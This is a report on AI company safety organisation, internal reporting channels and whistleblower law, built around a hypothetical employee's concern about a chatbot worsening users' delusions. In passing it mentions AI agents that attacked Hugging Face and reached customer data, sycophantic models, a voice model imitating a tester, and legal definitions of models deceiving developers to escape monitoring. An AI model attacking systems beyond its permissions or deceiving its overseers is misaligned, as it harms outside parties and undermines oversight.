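Internal testers also depend on the company for their pay and promotion, so it matters a lot who manages them. OpenAI changed who manages them repeatedly in 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February that the company had moved the team's seven members elsewhere. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left and OpenAI combined safety and research under a new vice president.

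In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The change reportedly came at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget reported a spokesperson's statement that the team still existed and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. Engadget apologised for its original article and said the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team.

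The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) added OpenAI's denial but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. According to The Next Web, nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks. If so, much of the disagreement is about whether to call this arrangement a team. OpenAI reportedly described the reorganisation as streamlining before its planned stock market flotation. Its written rules stayed in force. OpenAI (2026) had said in May that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing its most serious risks.

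There is a decent case for spreading safety work across engineering teams. The Next Web points out that people can file warnings with a central safety team and forget them, while specialists who sit with the engineers know the system better. NASA had a separate safety office before the Columbia accident, and its staff accepted critical risks without analysis. But embedded specialists may come to feel the same deadline pressure as the engineers, and a danger that falls between two specialties may be nobody's responsibility. An executive in charge of both research and safety also has to trade one against the other, the kind of conflict the Columbia investigators wanted NASA to avoid.

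The reorganisation evidently didn't prevent OpenAI from acting on bad results. In August the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, eWeek reports, and in September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. David Robinson, who left that autumn, thought the company's culture was more of a problem than any missing rule, according to The News International. The reorganisation may make little difference for Ruth, because her worry is not about cyberattacks, weapons or self-improving AI. The Preparedness team probably wouldn't have taken it up before July either.

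### Worries that are on nobody's list

Suppose Ruth's manager tells her that the red team tested the assistant and found nothing like the problem she describes. A clean test result is reassuring only if the testers had a fair chance of finding that problem. If they checked only for poisons and privacy leaks, their report should barely change his estimate of how likely she is to be right, so he needs to know what they were told to look for.

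Companies tend to add a harm to their safety tests after it has hurt someone. OpenAI announced two sensible but late additions in 2025. That spring, it promised formal checks for sycophancy after releasing a GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' unease. In October, after months of reports about users in crisis, it said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models.

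Red teams can find more when given a broader assignment. When OpenAI prepared GPT-4o's voice features in 2024, it asked more than 100 outside testers to look for new kinds of risk as well as attack known weak points. In one recorded test, the model suddenly shouted "No!" and continued in an imitation of the tester's voice. OpenAI could replay the recording, see immediately why it was alarming, and block all but the approved voices.

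During the same period, OpenAI noticed that some testers were talking to the model as if they had formed a bond with it. One said, "This is our last day together." The company wrote that such remarks seemed harmless but that their effects over longer periods needed study. It later worked with MIT researchers on a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people and published the results in March 2025, ten months after GPT-4o's launch. Testing had therefore turned up something close to Ruth's worry, though nobody had listed it in advance. But nobody could reproduce the possible harm in a short test, so OpenAI studied it while continuing to sell the product.

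### When the assignment is too open

Asking people to worry about anything produces many warnings that someone has to sort. The essay *Hindsight bias* argues that preventing the Challenger disaster would have meant attending to every warning that looked as serious as the O-rings, which would have cost much more than fixing the O-rings. A company that launched thirty products a year and held a premortem for each would collect over 500 reasons for failure, if each team listed as many as the game developers did. Most would be vague, duplicated, or impossible to act on ("users don't trust us"). Reports from trained attackers also need sorting. In the two-week prompt injection test of GPT-5, the outside groups reported 47 findings, which OpenAI reduced to ten notable issues.

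Miller and Rosenblum (2017) recommend premortems for national security strategies, but warn that some participants may use them to water down a plan or to drag out the process in a futile attempt to remove all risk. They also worry about leaks. For these reasons, they hold their own sessions quietly, with a trusted group and no written record. A company worried about lawsuits might like that approach, but it would then have no record of how it handled the concerns it rejected.

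A company could get most of the benefit of an open assignment by letting employees write part of the red team's list. With a tenth of the 9,000 hours it spent red-teaming GPT-5, OpenAI could have given 20 hours each to 45 employee concerns. Someone would have to choose the 45, preferring those with a believable mechanism and dropping any that other tests already cover. In 20 hours, a tester could sit with Ruth and read long chats, try to reproduce the pattern that bothered her, and report whether the three-week test was worth building, though that would not be enough time to simulate three months of conversation.

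## What do AI companies' internal reporting channels promise, and do such channels work?

If no red team takes up Ruth's concern, she can still report it through the channels AI companies keep for worried employees. OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies for theirs. At both companies, an employee who can name a broken rule gets a clearer process than one who has noticed a danger no rule covers.

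### OpenAI's two procedures

OpenAI first published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, after a public row over agreements that restricted what its staff could say. In January 2026 it replaced the three-page policy with a thirteen-page version. OpenAI now aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and, barring unusual circumstances, to send an update within 30 days. In some cases, such as discrimination complaints, it may also ask the employee 30 to 45 days after closing the case whether they have suffered retaliation.

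OpenAI sets out the timetable only for reports of misconduct, so Ruth can't count on it if she raises an AI safety concern. In that case, the Compliance team promises to tell her when its review has ended and to share the outcome "to the extent appropriate".

Outside assessors seem to have overlooked the difference. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists the timetable among the major improvements. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's twice-yearly comparison of AI companies, gives OpenAI full marks for prompt acknowledgement and feedback. That score is fair for reports of fraud but too generous for concerns like Ruth's.

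When an employee raises a safety concern, OpenAI's reviewers check only whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. That check could have exposed the engineers' unheard objections before Challenger's launch, but reviewers can complete it without learning whether the product is safe. The review can end if Compliance concludes that the concern "raises a business or policy decision" that the appropriate people have made or are making.

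OpenAI forbids retaliation for good-faith reports, including subtle forms such as deliberately isolating someone. It does not count "honest feedback or performance management" as retaliation. Any employer would need this exception, or nobody who had raised a concern could get a bad review. But the exception is hard to police. Burris's findings on how managers rate challengers suggest that a manager could give Ruth a low rating that he honestly believes in but would not have given if she had kept quiet.

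### Anthropic's channel for broken commitments

Anthropic employees have three main ways to report a safety concern: an emergency system for incidents of possible harmful use, a general forum for suggestions on improving safety, and an anonymous channel for reports that the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its written commitments on catastrophic risk.

Anthropic has published detailed rules only for its anonymous channel. It first published them in December 2025, issued an expanded version to staff in February 2026, and posted that version publicly in March. According to a log the company keeps, the update lets employees ask informally whether something might breach the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Such questions do not trigger an investigation. Formal reports go by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the RSP, and the board receives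 quarterly updates.

AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), a review of the December version, identifies the officer as Jared Kaplan and notes that reports about his conduct go to Anthropic's president instead. That avoids one conflict of interest but perhaps leaves another, because in 2025 the officer shared the final say on releases with the chief executive. An employee who thinks a release breached the RSP may therefore be reporting to one of the people who approved it, even if she isn't accusing him of anything.

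AIWI also praised Anthropic for promising to check compliance with its reporting policy through monitoring, internal reviews and external reviews. AIWI says no other frontier AI company had publicly made such a promise.

A channel for reporting broken commitments covers only what the company has committed to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February and July. Several of the changes were minor, but the Future of Life Institute criticises the February rewrite for weakening Anthropic's promises to pause development. When a company drops a promise, its employees can no longer report a breach of it, even if they think the danger is as great as before.

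### Where Ruth's concern could stall

Suppose Ruth took her worry about long conversations to each company.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Does it qualify for the published procedure? | Yes, as an AI safety concern | No, unless somebody also breached the RSP |
| Who receives it? | Compliance | Readers of the general forum |
| Must anyone investigate? | No, but Compliance must review it | Nothing published |
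| Deadline for an answer | None | None published |
| Appeal | None published | None published |

If an OpenAI employee raises a concern two weeks before an AI assistant launches, her manager is supposed to listen and escalate it promptly, but he also has a launch to deliver, so the concern might stop with him. If she goes to Compliance instead, its staff will need advice from someone who understands how the assistant behaves. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the people handling reports can consult internal AI experts under confidentiality safeguards and can hire outside experts without asking management. With so little time, they would probably ask an insider, and the best-informed insiders are likely to be the people who built the assistant.

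The expert might say that the launch committee already knows nobody has tested long conversations. Compliance could then reasonably decide that the right people were making a business decision, and tell Ruth that the review was over. Everyone would have followed the policy without anyone reading a long conversation. Compliance could also send the concern up to the Safety Advisory Group, but that group works mainly from a framework for severe harm.

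At Anthropic, the forum is the natural place for her concern. It could work well if a colleague with the right skills and a free week reads her post, but the company has not said publicly who must answer a post, or by when. If she asks informally about the RSP, she will probably learn that it doesn't apply, because its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. The emergency system is for incidents, and so far there hasn't been one.

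Ruth might have one more route at Anthropic. The company says it also has a broader internal whistleblowing policy, which it has not published, covering the law, company policies and its own standards. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, it ticked a box confirming that its whistleblowing policy explicitly covers credible safety concerns that may not violate any specific policy. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check the policy or find out what happens to such a concern after someone reports it.

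Under the published rules, Ruth would be better off at OpenAI, where a named team has to track her concern and reply. If she had instead discovered that Anthropic had skipped a test required by the RSP, she could report it directly to the responsible executive, and the board should hear about it within about three months, though that could still be long after the launch.

OpenAI could improve its review considerably by also asking what it would take to check the concern before the product launches. Neither company would have to call this an investigation.

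### How other companies compare

The Future of Life Institute scores whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 items, grouped under reporting channels, protection, investigations, governance and AI safety. The table combines the institute's 2026 results with those from two earlier editions of its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

| Company | July 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 | Policy public in July 2026? |
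|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 | Only for breaches of the RSP |
| Google | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.6 | No |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Meta | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 | No |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | No |
| Alibaba | not rated | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Mistral | not rated | not rated | 0.5 | No |
| DeepSeek and Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

For comparison, in July 2025 the institute gave 8.35 to the international standard for such systems, ISO 37002.

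The score differences among the top three mean very little. The institute gives OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, although according to OpenAI's policy, the company can write back to an anonymous reporter through the Integrity Line. Full marks on that item would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6, level with Google's.

Google's score is more puzzling because it more than tripled in a year even though the company hasn't published its policy. The institute relied largely on Google's answers to a questionnaire, which outsiders can't compare with the policy. A score of zero can mean that the institute found no information, not that the company has no channel. Mistral, for example, says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel, but it hasn't published the policy and has published little about how the channel works.

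A good score is also weak evidence of how a company treats people who speak up. Meta's score more than doubled between November 2025 and July 2026, but in the same index the institute warns that Meta undermines its reasonable policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee and suppressing dissent in other ways.

None of the 29 scored items directly measures whether a company has to examine a hazard that its policies don't mention, which is what Ruth needs to know. Anthropic gets 10 for its AI safety provisions and OpenAI gets 6, mostly because Anthropic protects more kinds of report, such as disclosures that a company deceived outside evaluators. AIWI's assessment of OpenAI's 2026 policy is more relevant to her problem. It found that the policy fully or partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, but offered no appeal, didn't make clear whether Compliance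 is independent, and gave no sign that anyone measures whether the system works. The policy also lacked some specific commitments that California law requires of internal channels, including monthly updates to the person who reported.

### Why companies keep their policies private

When the Future of Life Institute asked companies why they kept their policies private, Meta answered that its policy is available to all its personnel and that its public Code of Conduct summarises it, but gave no reason for withholding the full text. Google reported no changes since the previous year and skipped the question. Transformer's December 2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, replied when a journalist asked whether they would publish their policies.

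According to the article, executives in general fear that dissent will make their companies unmanageable and that staff will give away trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. The Information reported that AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have used the trade-secret argument when lobbying against laws that protect whistleblowers. Outside AI, companies may hesitate to set up reporting procedures because they worry about disruption and the stock market's reaction to a report, according to an IZA World of Labor review of the research.

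An angry employee could leak trade secrets such as a model's design, so companies have good reason to limit what employees disclose. They can still publish their rules for reporting a concern, which contain no trade secrets, as AIWI's *AI Companies*, an open call for publication, points out. In January, OpenAI (2026) published its whole policy and, in the same post, reminded current and former staff that they may not reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures.

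Some companies may not want outsiders to hold them to the text. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for publication. He declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

### Do firms with busy hotlines get into less trouble?

The largest study of internal channels suggests that they do some good. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American firms, using data from the hotline supplier NAVEX. Firms with more internal reports faced fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and the amounts were lower.

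Firms that used their internal reporting systems more actively had modestly fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) gives figures from an earlier draft, which compared firms one standard deviation apart in how actively they used their systems. That is roughly the gap between an average firm and one that uses its hotline more than five-sixths of firms do. The more active firm had 3.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9 per cent less in settlements. Over three years, counting material lawsuits, the differences were 6.9 and 20.4 per cent.

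The draft also found no evidence that more employees complained to regulators at firms with active hotlines. This offers some reassurance to managers who fear that encouraging reports will bring in regulators.

Because the study is correlational, something other than the hotlines may explain the difference. Differences in misconduct would make the result more impressive, because firms with more misconduct should have both more reports and more lawsuits, yet the researchers found that firms with more reports had fewer lawsuits. Differences in resources are a more serious concern. Financial Advisor's *Whistleblowing Can Signal That Your Firm Is Doing Something Right* quotes the point that larger, more profitable firms can spend more on good governance of every kind. Size may not be the reason, since Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* reports that employees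 used the systems more at smaller firms. But these firms were also older and more profitable, and a well-run, profitable firm might have both a trusted hotline and few lawsuits even if the hotline did nothing.

The draft's measure of active use combined how many reports employees made, how much information they gave and how often managers followed up. If the benefits of active use came mostly from the follow-up, a company would gain little by just advertising its hotline.

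These findings are only distantly relevant to Ruth's case. The researchers counted lawsuits and fines, not accidents, and many hotline reports concern personnel matters. A hotline that uncovers harassment early can save a firm a lot in settlements without ever catching an unsafe product. AIWI cites a survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS, which sells reporting systems. In it, a third of the companies that had lost money through misconduct uncovered over 80 per cent of the damage through their reporting channels. This survey, too, measured financial losses.

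Some reporting channels are difficult even to use. In a field study published in 2020, Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School sent inquiries about supposed misconduct to nearly 250 corporate hotlines. He ran into an obstacle to reporting at about a fifth of the firms. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of AI companies' channels, although it would cost very little.

### Anonymity, feedback and trust

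Anonymity makes it safer for an employee to report, but the people who receive the report may take it less seriously. In a 2012 experiment by Cynthia Guthrie, Carolyn Strand Norman and Jacob Rose, heads of internal audit judged anonymous allegations less credible than signed ones. Their judgment may be reasonable, because an investigator can't easily question someone he can't identify. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer two-way anonymous messaging, which reduces that problem.

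It would help Ruth less than someone reporting a forged invoice. A reviewer can understand an invoice without the reporter explaining it, but Ruth's evidence is an impression she formed over several weeks, and she would need to sit down with the reviewer and go through particular conversations. She has also already raised the concern with her manager, so he would know at once who had sent it.

Hospitals provide better evidence on feedback, because their staff report hazards and near misses as well as misconduct. In a study published in 2006, Sue Evans and colleagues surveyed 773 doctors and nurses in South Australia. Lack of feedback was the most common barrier to reporting, named by 58 per cent of the doctors and 62 per cent of the nurses. This fits the research on employee silence. If OpenAI tells Ruth only that its review has concluded, she will have little reason to use the channel again,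 even if the review was excellent.

There is little evidence about trust inside AI companies. AIWI, a whistleblowers' organisation, interviewed current and former insiders and concluded that many did not know or understand their company's reporting system. In its anonymous survey, one person expected that using official channels "would likely result in subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Another felt uncomfortable even asking how the procedure worked. AIWI does not say how many people shared these views, and insiders who distrust their employer are probably more willing to talk to such an organisation. A company that wanted to show that these views were unusual could survey its own staff and publish the answers.

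AIWI also warns that internal reporting can be dangerous. According to figures it cites from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, 95 per cent of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally. But this doesn't show how likely retaliation is. AIWI also says that in 2021 about three-quarters of the people behind the regulator's successful cases had gone to their employer first. If most whistleblowers start inside the company, most victims of retaliation will have done so too. A manager also can't punish someone for a report he doesn't know about. To judge her own risk, Ruth would need to know what share of internal reporters suffered retaliation.

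Even a channel that employees trust can only pass on a warning, not make executives act on it. The two OpenAI employees who complained about poor monitoring in 2026 had already reached top executives by email, so Compliance would have added little by forwarding the message. A formal review could have helped if it had required the executives to write down their reasons, or had given the power to insist on monitoring to someone who didn't have a release date to meet.

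### What nobody publishes

No major AI company regularly publishes how many concerns its employees raise or what happens to them. The Future of Life Institute gave all nine companies it assessed a zero for measuring the effectiveness of their channels. Anthropic has come closest. AIWI reports that the company once informally shared information about its channel's use as part of a review with METR.

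Companies in other industries do better at publishing whistleblowing statistics. The institute says Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish them annually, and AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54 per cent published some. These statistics mostly concern misconduct, but a company could count safety concerns in the same way.

AI companies could object that publication might expose the people who reported. If a small company announced that it had received one concern about its new voice feature, colleagues could probably guess who raised it. Annual totals would mostly avoid this problem. Aviation publishes far more than totals. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report hazards, whether or not anyone broke a rule, to a system that NASA runs for the American aviation regulator. Its staff remove identifying details and put many of the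 reports in a public database.

An AI company could start by reporting four figures each year: how many safety concerns employees raised before a launch, how many led to a test or a change, how long a typical answer took, and how many answers came after launch. Ruth would learn more from the last figure than from most of OpenAI's thirteen-page policy.

A low total, such as three concerns in a year, could mean that the products were safe, that managers had settled most worries in conversation, or that people were afraid to write anything down. A company could help readers tell these apart by publishing the results of an anonymous staff survey alongside the totals. The Future of Life Institute suggests, as a mark of good practice, that at least 70 per cent of staff agree they can raise safety concerns without fear.

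## What may an employee do outside the company, and what does the law protect?

If Compliance tells Ruth that its review is over and the assistant will launch unchanged, she may consider going outside the company by writing to a regulator, talking to a researcher or a journalist, or resigning and explaining why. In California, where most of the big American AI companies have their headquarters, the law would protect her in very few of these cases.

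### Dangers that break no law

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. They can report it to the government or to someone with authority inside the company. According to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide by the legal research institute LawAI, the law's most important gap is that it doesn't cover reports of serious risks to public safety when no existing law is broken. Ruth knows of no law against selling an assistant that might feed a user's delusions, so section 1102.5 probably wouldn't protect her.

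In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They also complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" (quoted in Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to tolerate open criticism that gives away no trade secrets. They also asked them not to punish employees who go public after the other routes have failed.

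The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because it would let each employee decide when the other routes had failed. But if employees can never go public, the company can ignore a warning for as long as the officials who receive it do nothing.

The signatories had particular reason to worry about contracts because OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign although he stood to lose nearly $2 million. After the news site Vox reported on the terms that May, OpenAI dropped them and he kept his equity. AIWI says his decision to speak publicly helped start the movement that produced the letter.

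### What California's SB 53 requires

California closed part of the gap with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large" and have extra duties. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to qualify as of January 2026, and only OpenAI was large. Other companies have probably qualified since.

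Under SB 53, "covered employees" can report a danger that breaks no law. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines them as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include harmful theft of a model's weights, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. LawAI points out that a court could read the definition to include anyone with security duties, or only specialists in catastrophic risk. Contractors aren't covered, although companies often hire them as red-teamers.

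The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
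- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

LawAI notes that this excludes, for example, a cyberattack that a person directs, however large it is. It also excludes hundreds of deaths that happen separately over several months.

The employee also needs "reasonable cause" to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. She doesn't have to be right or have a test result, so the standard of proof is lower than the one Ruth's manager set. But a general fear of AI is unlikely to count as specific, and the law doesn't specify how probable a harm must be to count as substantial. A 2 per cent chance of 5,000 deaths might qualify, but an incident certain to kill 49 people and injure nobody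 else would not.

#### Whom she can tell

According to the list of permitted recipients that FindLaw reproduces, a covered employee can report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. She can also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. LawAI doubts that a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. Journalists, outside safety researchers and the public are not on the list, and the law has no exception for imminent danger.

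Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give each person who uses it monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, they must report to their officers and directors, except those accused in a report.

An employee with a speculative concern can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause for that belief. The law doesn't forbid the company from trying to identify her, and if it succeeds, she may have no claim under SB 53 for retaliation over an honest hunch.

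#### If the company punishes her

An employee who sues must show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge can also order temporary relief before the case ends, and must consider whether the punishment would deter other employees from using their rights.

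These rules are fairly generous to employees, but the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which a company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about every ten and a half minutes. A lawsuit could cost the company far more, though lawyers disagree about how much. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's advice to employers, expects employees to be able to recover damages for any harm they suffer. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* says the remedies are ambiguous and don't include compensatory or punitive damages, and it predicts long and expensive litigation.

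### Three concerns under SB 53

Suppose Ruth has two colleagues who are also worried. Omar monitors AI agents during security tests and fears that the next test could let them attack other companies. Lena tests models for biological dangers. She has seen the new model correct mistakes in instructions for growing a dangerous virus, though she doesn't know whether a beginner could succeed with its help. The company promised in its published safety framework to run a test for this danger, but it has skipped that test.

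| | Ruth | Omar | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered employee? | Probably not | Probably | Almost certainly |
| Listed kind of harm? | No | Yes, a cyberattack without human oversight | Yes, help with a biological weapon |
| Large enough, in one incident? | No, people are hurt one at a time | Doubtful | Plausibly |
| Protected under SB 53? | Almost certainly not | Uncertain | Very probably |

Omar would need a reason to expect far more harm than the agents that attacked Hugging Face caused. They took private code and reached customer data, but nobody has suggested that they did $1 billion of damage. He might do better to check whether the company is doing all the monitoring it promised in its published framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow these frameworks. Any employee, covered or not, can report a breach of that duty under section 1102.5.

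Lena is in the strongest position because she can report both the danger and the skipped test. But SB 53 protects only her job. It doesn't require the company to delay the launch while the Attorney General reads her report, and LawAI finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law.

Ruth could also look for a broken rule. Another California law, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. An assistant that remembers months of intimate conversation may count as a companion chatbot. If her company has no such protocol, section 1102.5 would protect her for reporting that. It still wouldn't protect her for reporting her main concern, that the assistant could make delusions worse.

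### Is the threshold too high?

Critics mostly object to how few people and dangers SB 53 covers. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that early drafts also protected contractors, and that the legislature weakened every major provision before the governor signed the bill. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* argues that the law relies on a vaguely defined group of employees to risk their livelihoods by reporting imminent harm, when it could have required companies to report it. It also criticizes the lack of protection for outside evaluators, who have less to lose by speaking frankly.

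There is a reasonable case for a high threshold. Every report may contain trade secrets, and the Attorney General's staff have little expertise in judging whether a model is dangerous. If any worry about a product qualified, they might receive thousands of reports and overlook Lena's. An employee who expected to lose her job could also file a vague warning and then claim that her dismissal was retaliation.

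But these arguments better support limiting who may receive a report than limiting which dangers it may describe. SB 53 already excludes newspapers and competitors as recipients. Officials could sort reports by urgency while the law still protected employees who sent less urgent ones. New York's general whistleblower law has a much lower threshold and, according to LawAI, can cover significant harm to even one person. Nobody seems to have measured how many groundless reports that law produces, which would be the most useful evidence for choosing between the two thresholds.

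### Protection elsewhere

Ruth would have more protection if she worked in New York. Section 740 of that state's Labor Law protects employees who report a practice that they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if it breaks no law. It also covers former employees and individual contractors. They can report to a supervisor or a public body, which includes members of Congress. In most cases they must first make a good-faith effort to tell the employer, as Ruth has done.

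New York's AI law, the RAISE Act, adds no whistleblower protections. An early version included them, but the legislature removed them before passing the bill in June 2025. The governor signed the law in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It mainly requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

In the European Union, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act, starting in August 2026 according to Longterm Wiki. An employee's report must therefore again involve a broken rule. But the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks (large-scale dangers to the public), so a developer that ignores such a risk may be breaking the law. Unlike SB 53, the directive also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time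 or there is an imminent danger. An engineer in San Francisco may find it hard to use European law against her American employer.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary but covers more of what happens inside a company. Under its safety chapter, companies that sign agree to promote a healthy risk culture. Signs of this include staff being able to challenge decisions about systemic risk, anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that people use. The companies also promise not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks, if the workers reasonably believe the information is true. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

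Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, and an employee who won her case could get her job back with double back pay. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* considers a case very close to Ruth's, in which an employee warns that a model causes emotional attachment and contributes to psychotic episodes. It concludes that SB 53 probably would not protect the warning but the federal bill certainly would.

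| Law | Status | Must someone have broken a law? | Would it protect Ruth's report to a regulator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's section 1102.5 | In force | Yes | Only if she finds a broken rule |
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No, if the risk is catastrophic | Almost certainly not |
| New York's section 740 | In force | No | Probably, if she worked there |
| RAISE Act | Due in January 2027 | Has no whistleblower rule | No |
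| EU AI Act and directive | Applies since August 2026 | Yes, the AI Act itself | Uncertain |
| Federal bill | Congress had not passed it by August 2026 | No | Probably |

So Ruth's legal protection depends more on where she works than on how strong her evidence is. For decades, U.S. federal law has protected nuclear power and aviation workers who report safety concerns, so the bill would bring protections in AI closer to those in other hazardous industries.

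### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people for mishandling "sensitive information outside established company procedures". They were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had worked on safety, and Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026), all three had been posting about AI safety in the preceding weeks. Balesni had written that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy to be allowed to say so.

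Each gives a different account of why OpenAI dismissed them. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate the attack. He says OpenAI told him in a meeting, but not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting work and never removed it, although she had asked it to. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Forlini reports that, in a joint letter, they deny leaking concerns about the monitoring of the Astra model to The Information.

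OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR. This account is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says he heard, and with The Straits Times' report that the violations included work involving an outside evaluator.

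Later in October, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) identified the expert as Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators who had worked with METR. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

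Disappearing messages look suspicious to an investigator, but many people in the technology industry use them routinely. OpenAI also had good reason to worry about leaks. Police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room, according to Free Press Journal.

#### What the law covers in this dispute

Neither METR nor Greenblatt is a permitted recipient under SB 53, so the law would not protect the three for anything they told either one, even if they had described a real catastrophic danger. It might have protected them if they had sent the same information to the Attorney General.

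The law could still help the dismissed employees if they had raised qualifying concerns with their managers. They would have to show that those concerns contributed to their dismissals, and OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. OpenAI would probably win if it could show that they had leaked model designs, but it might struggle if its only evidence was disappearing messages and an old email permission.

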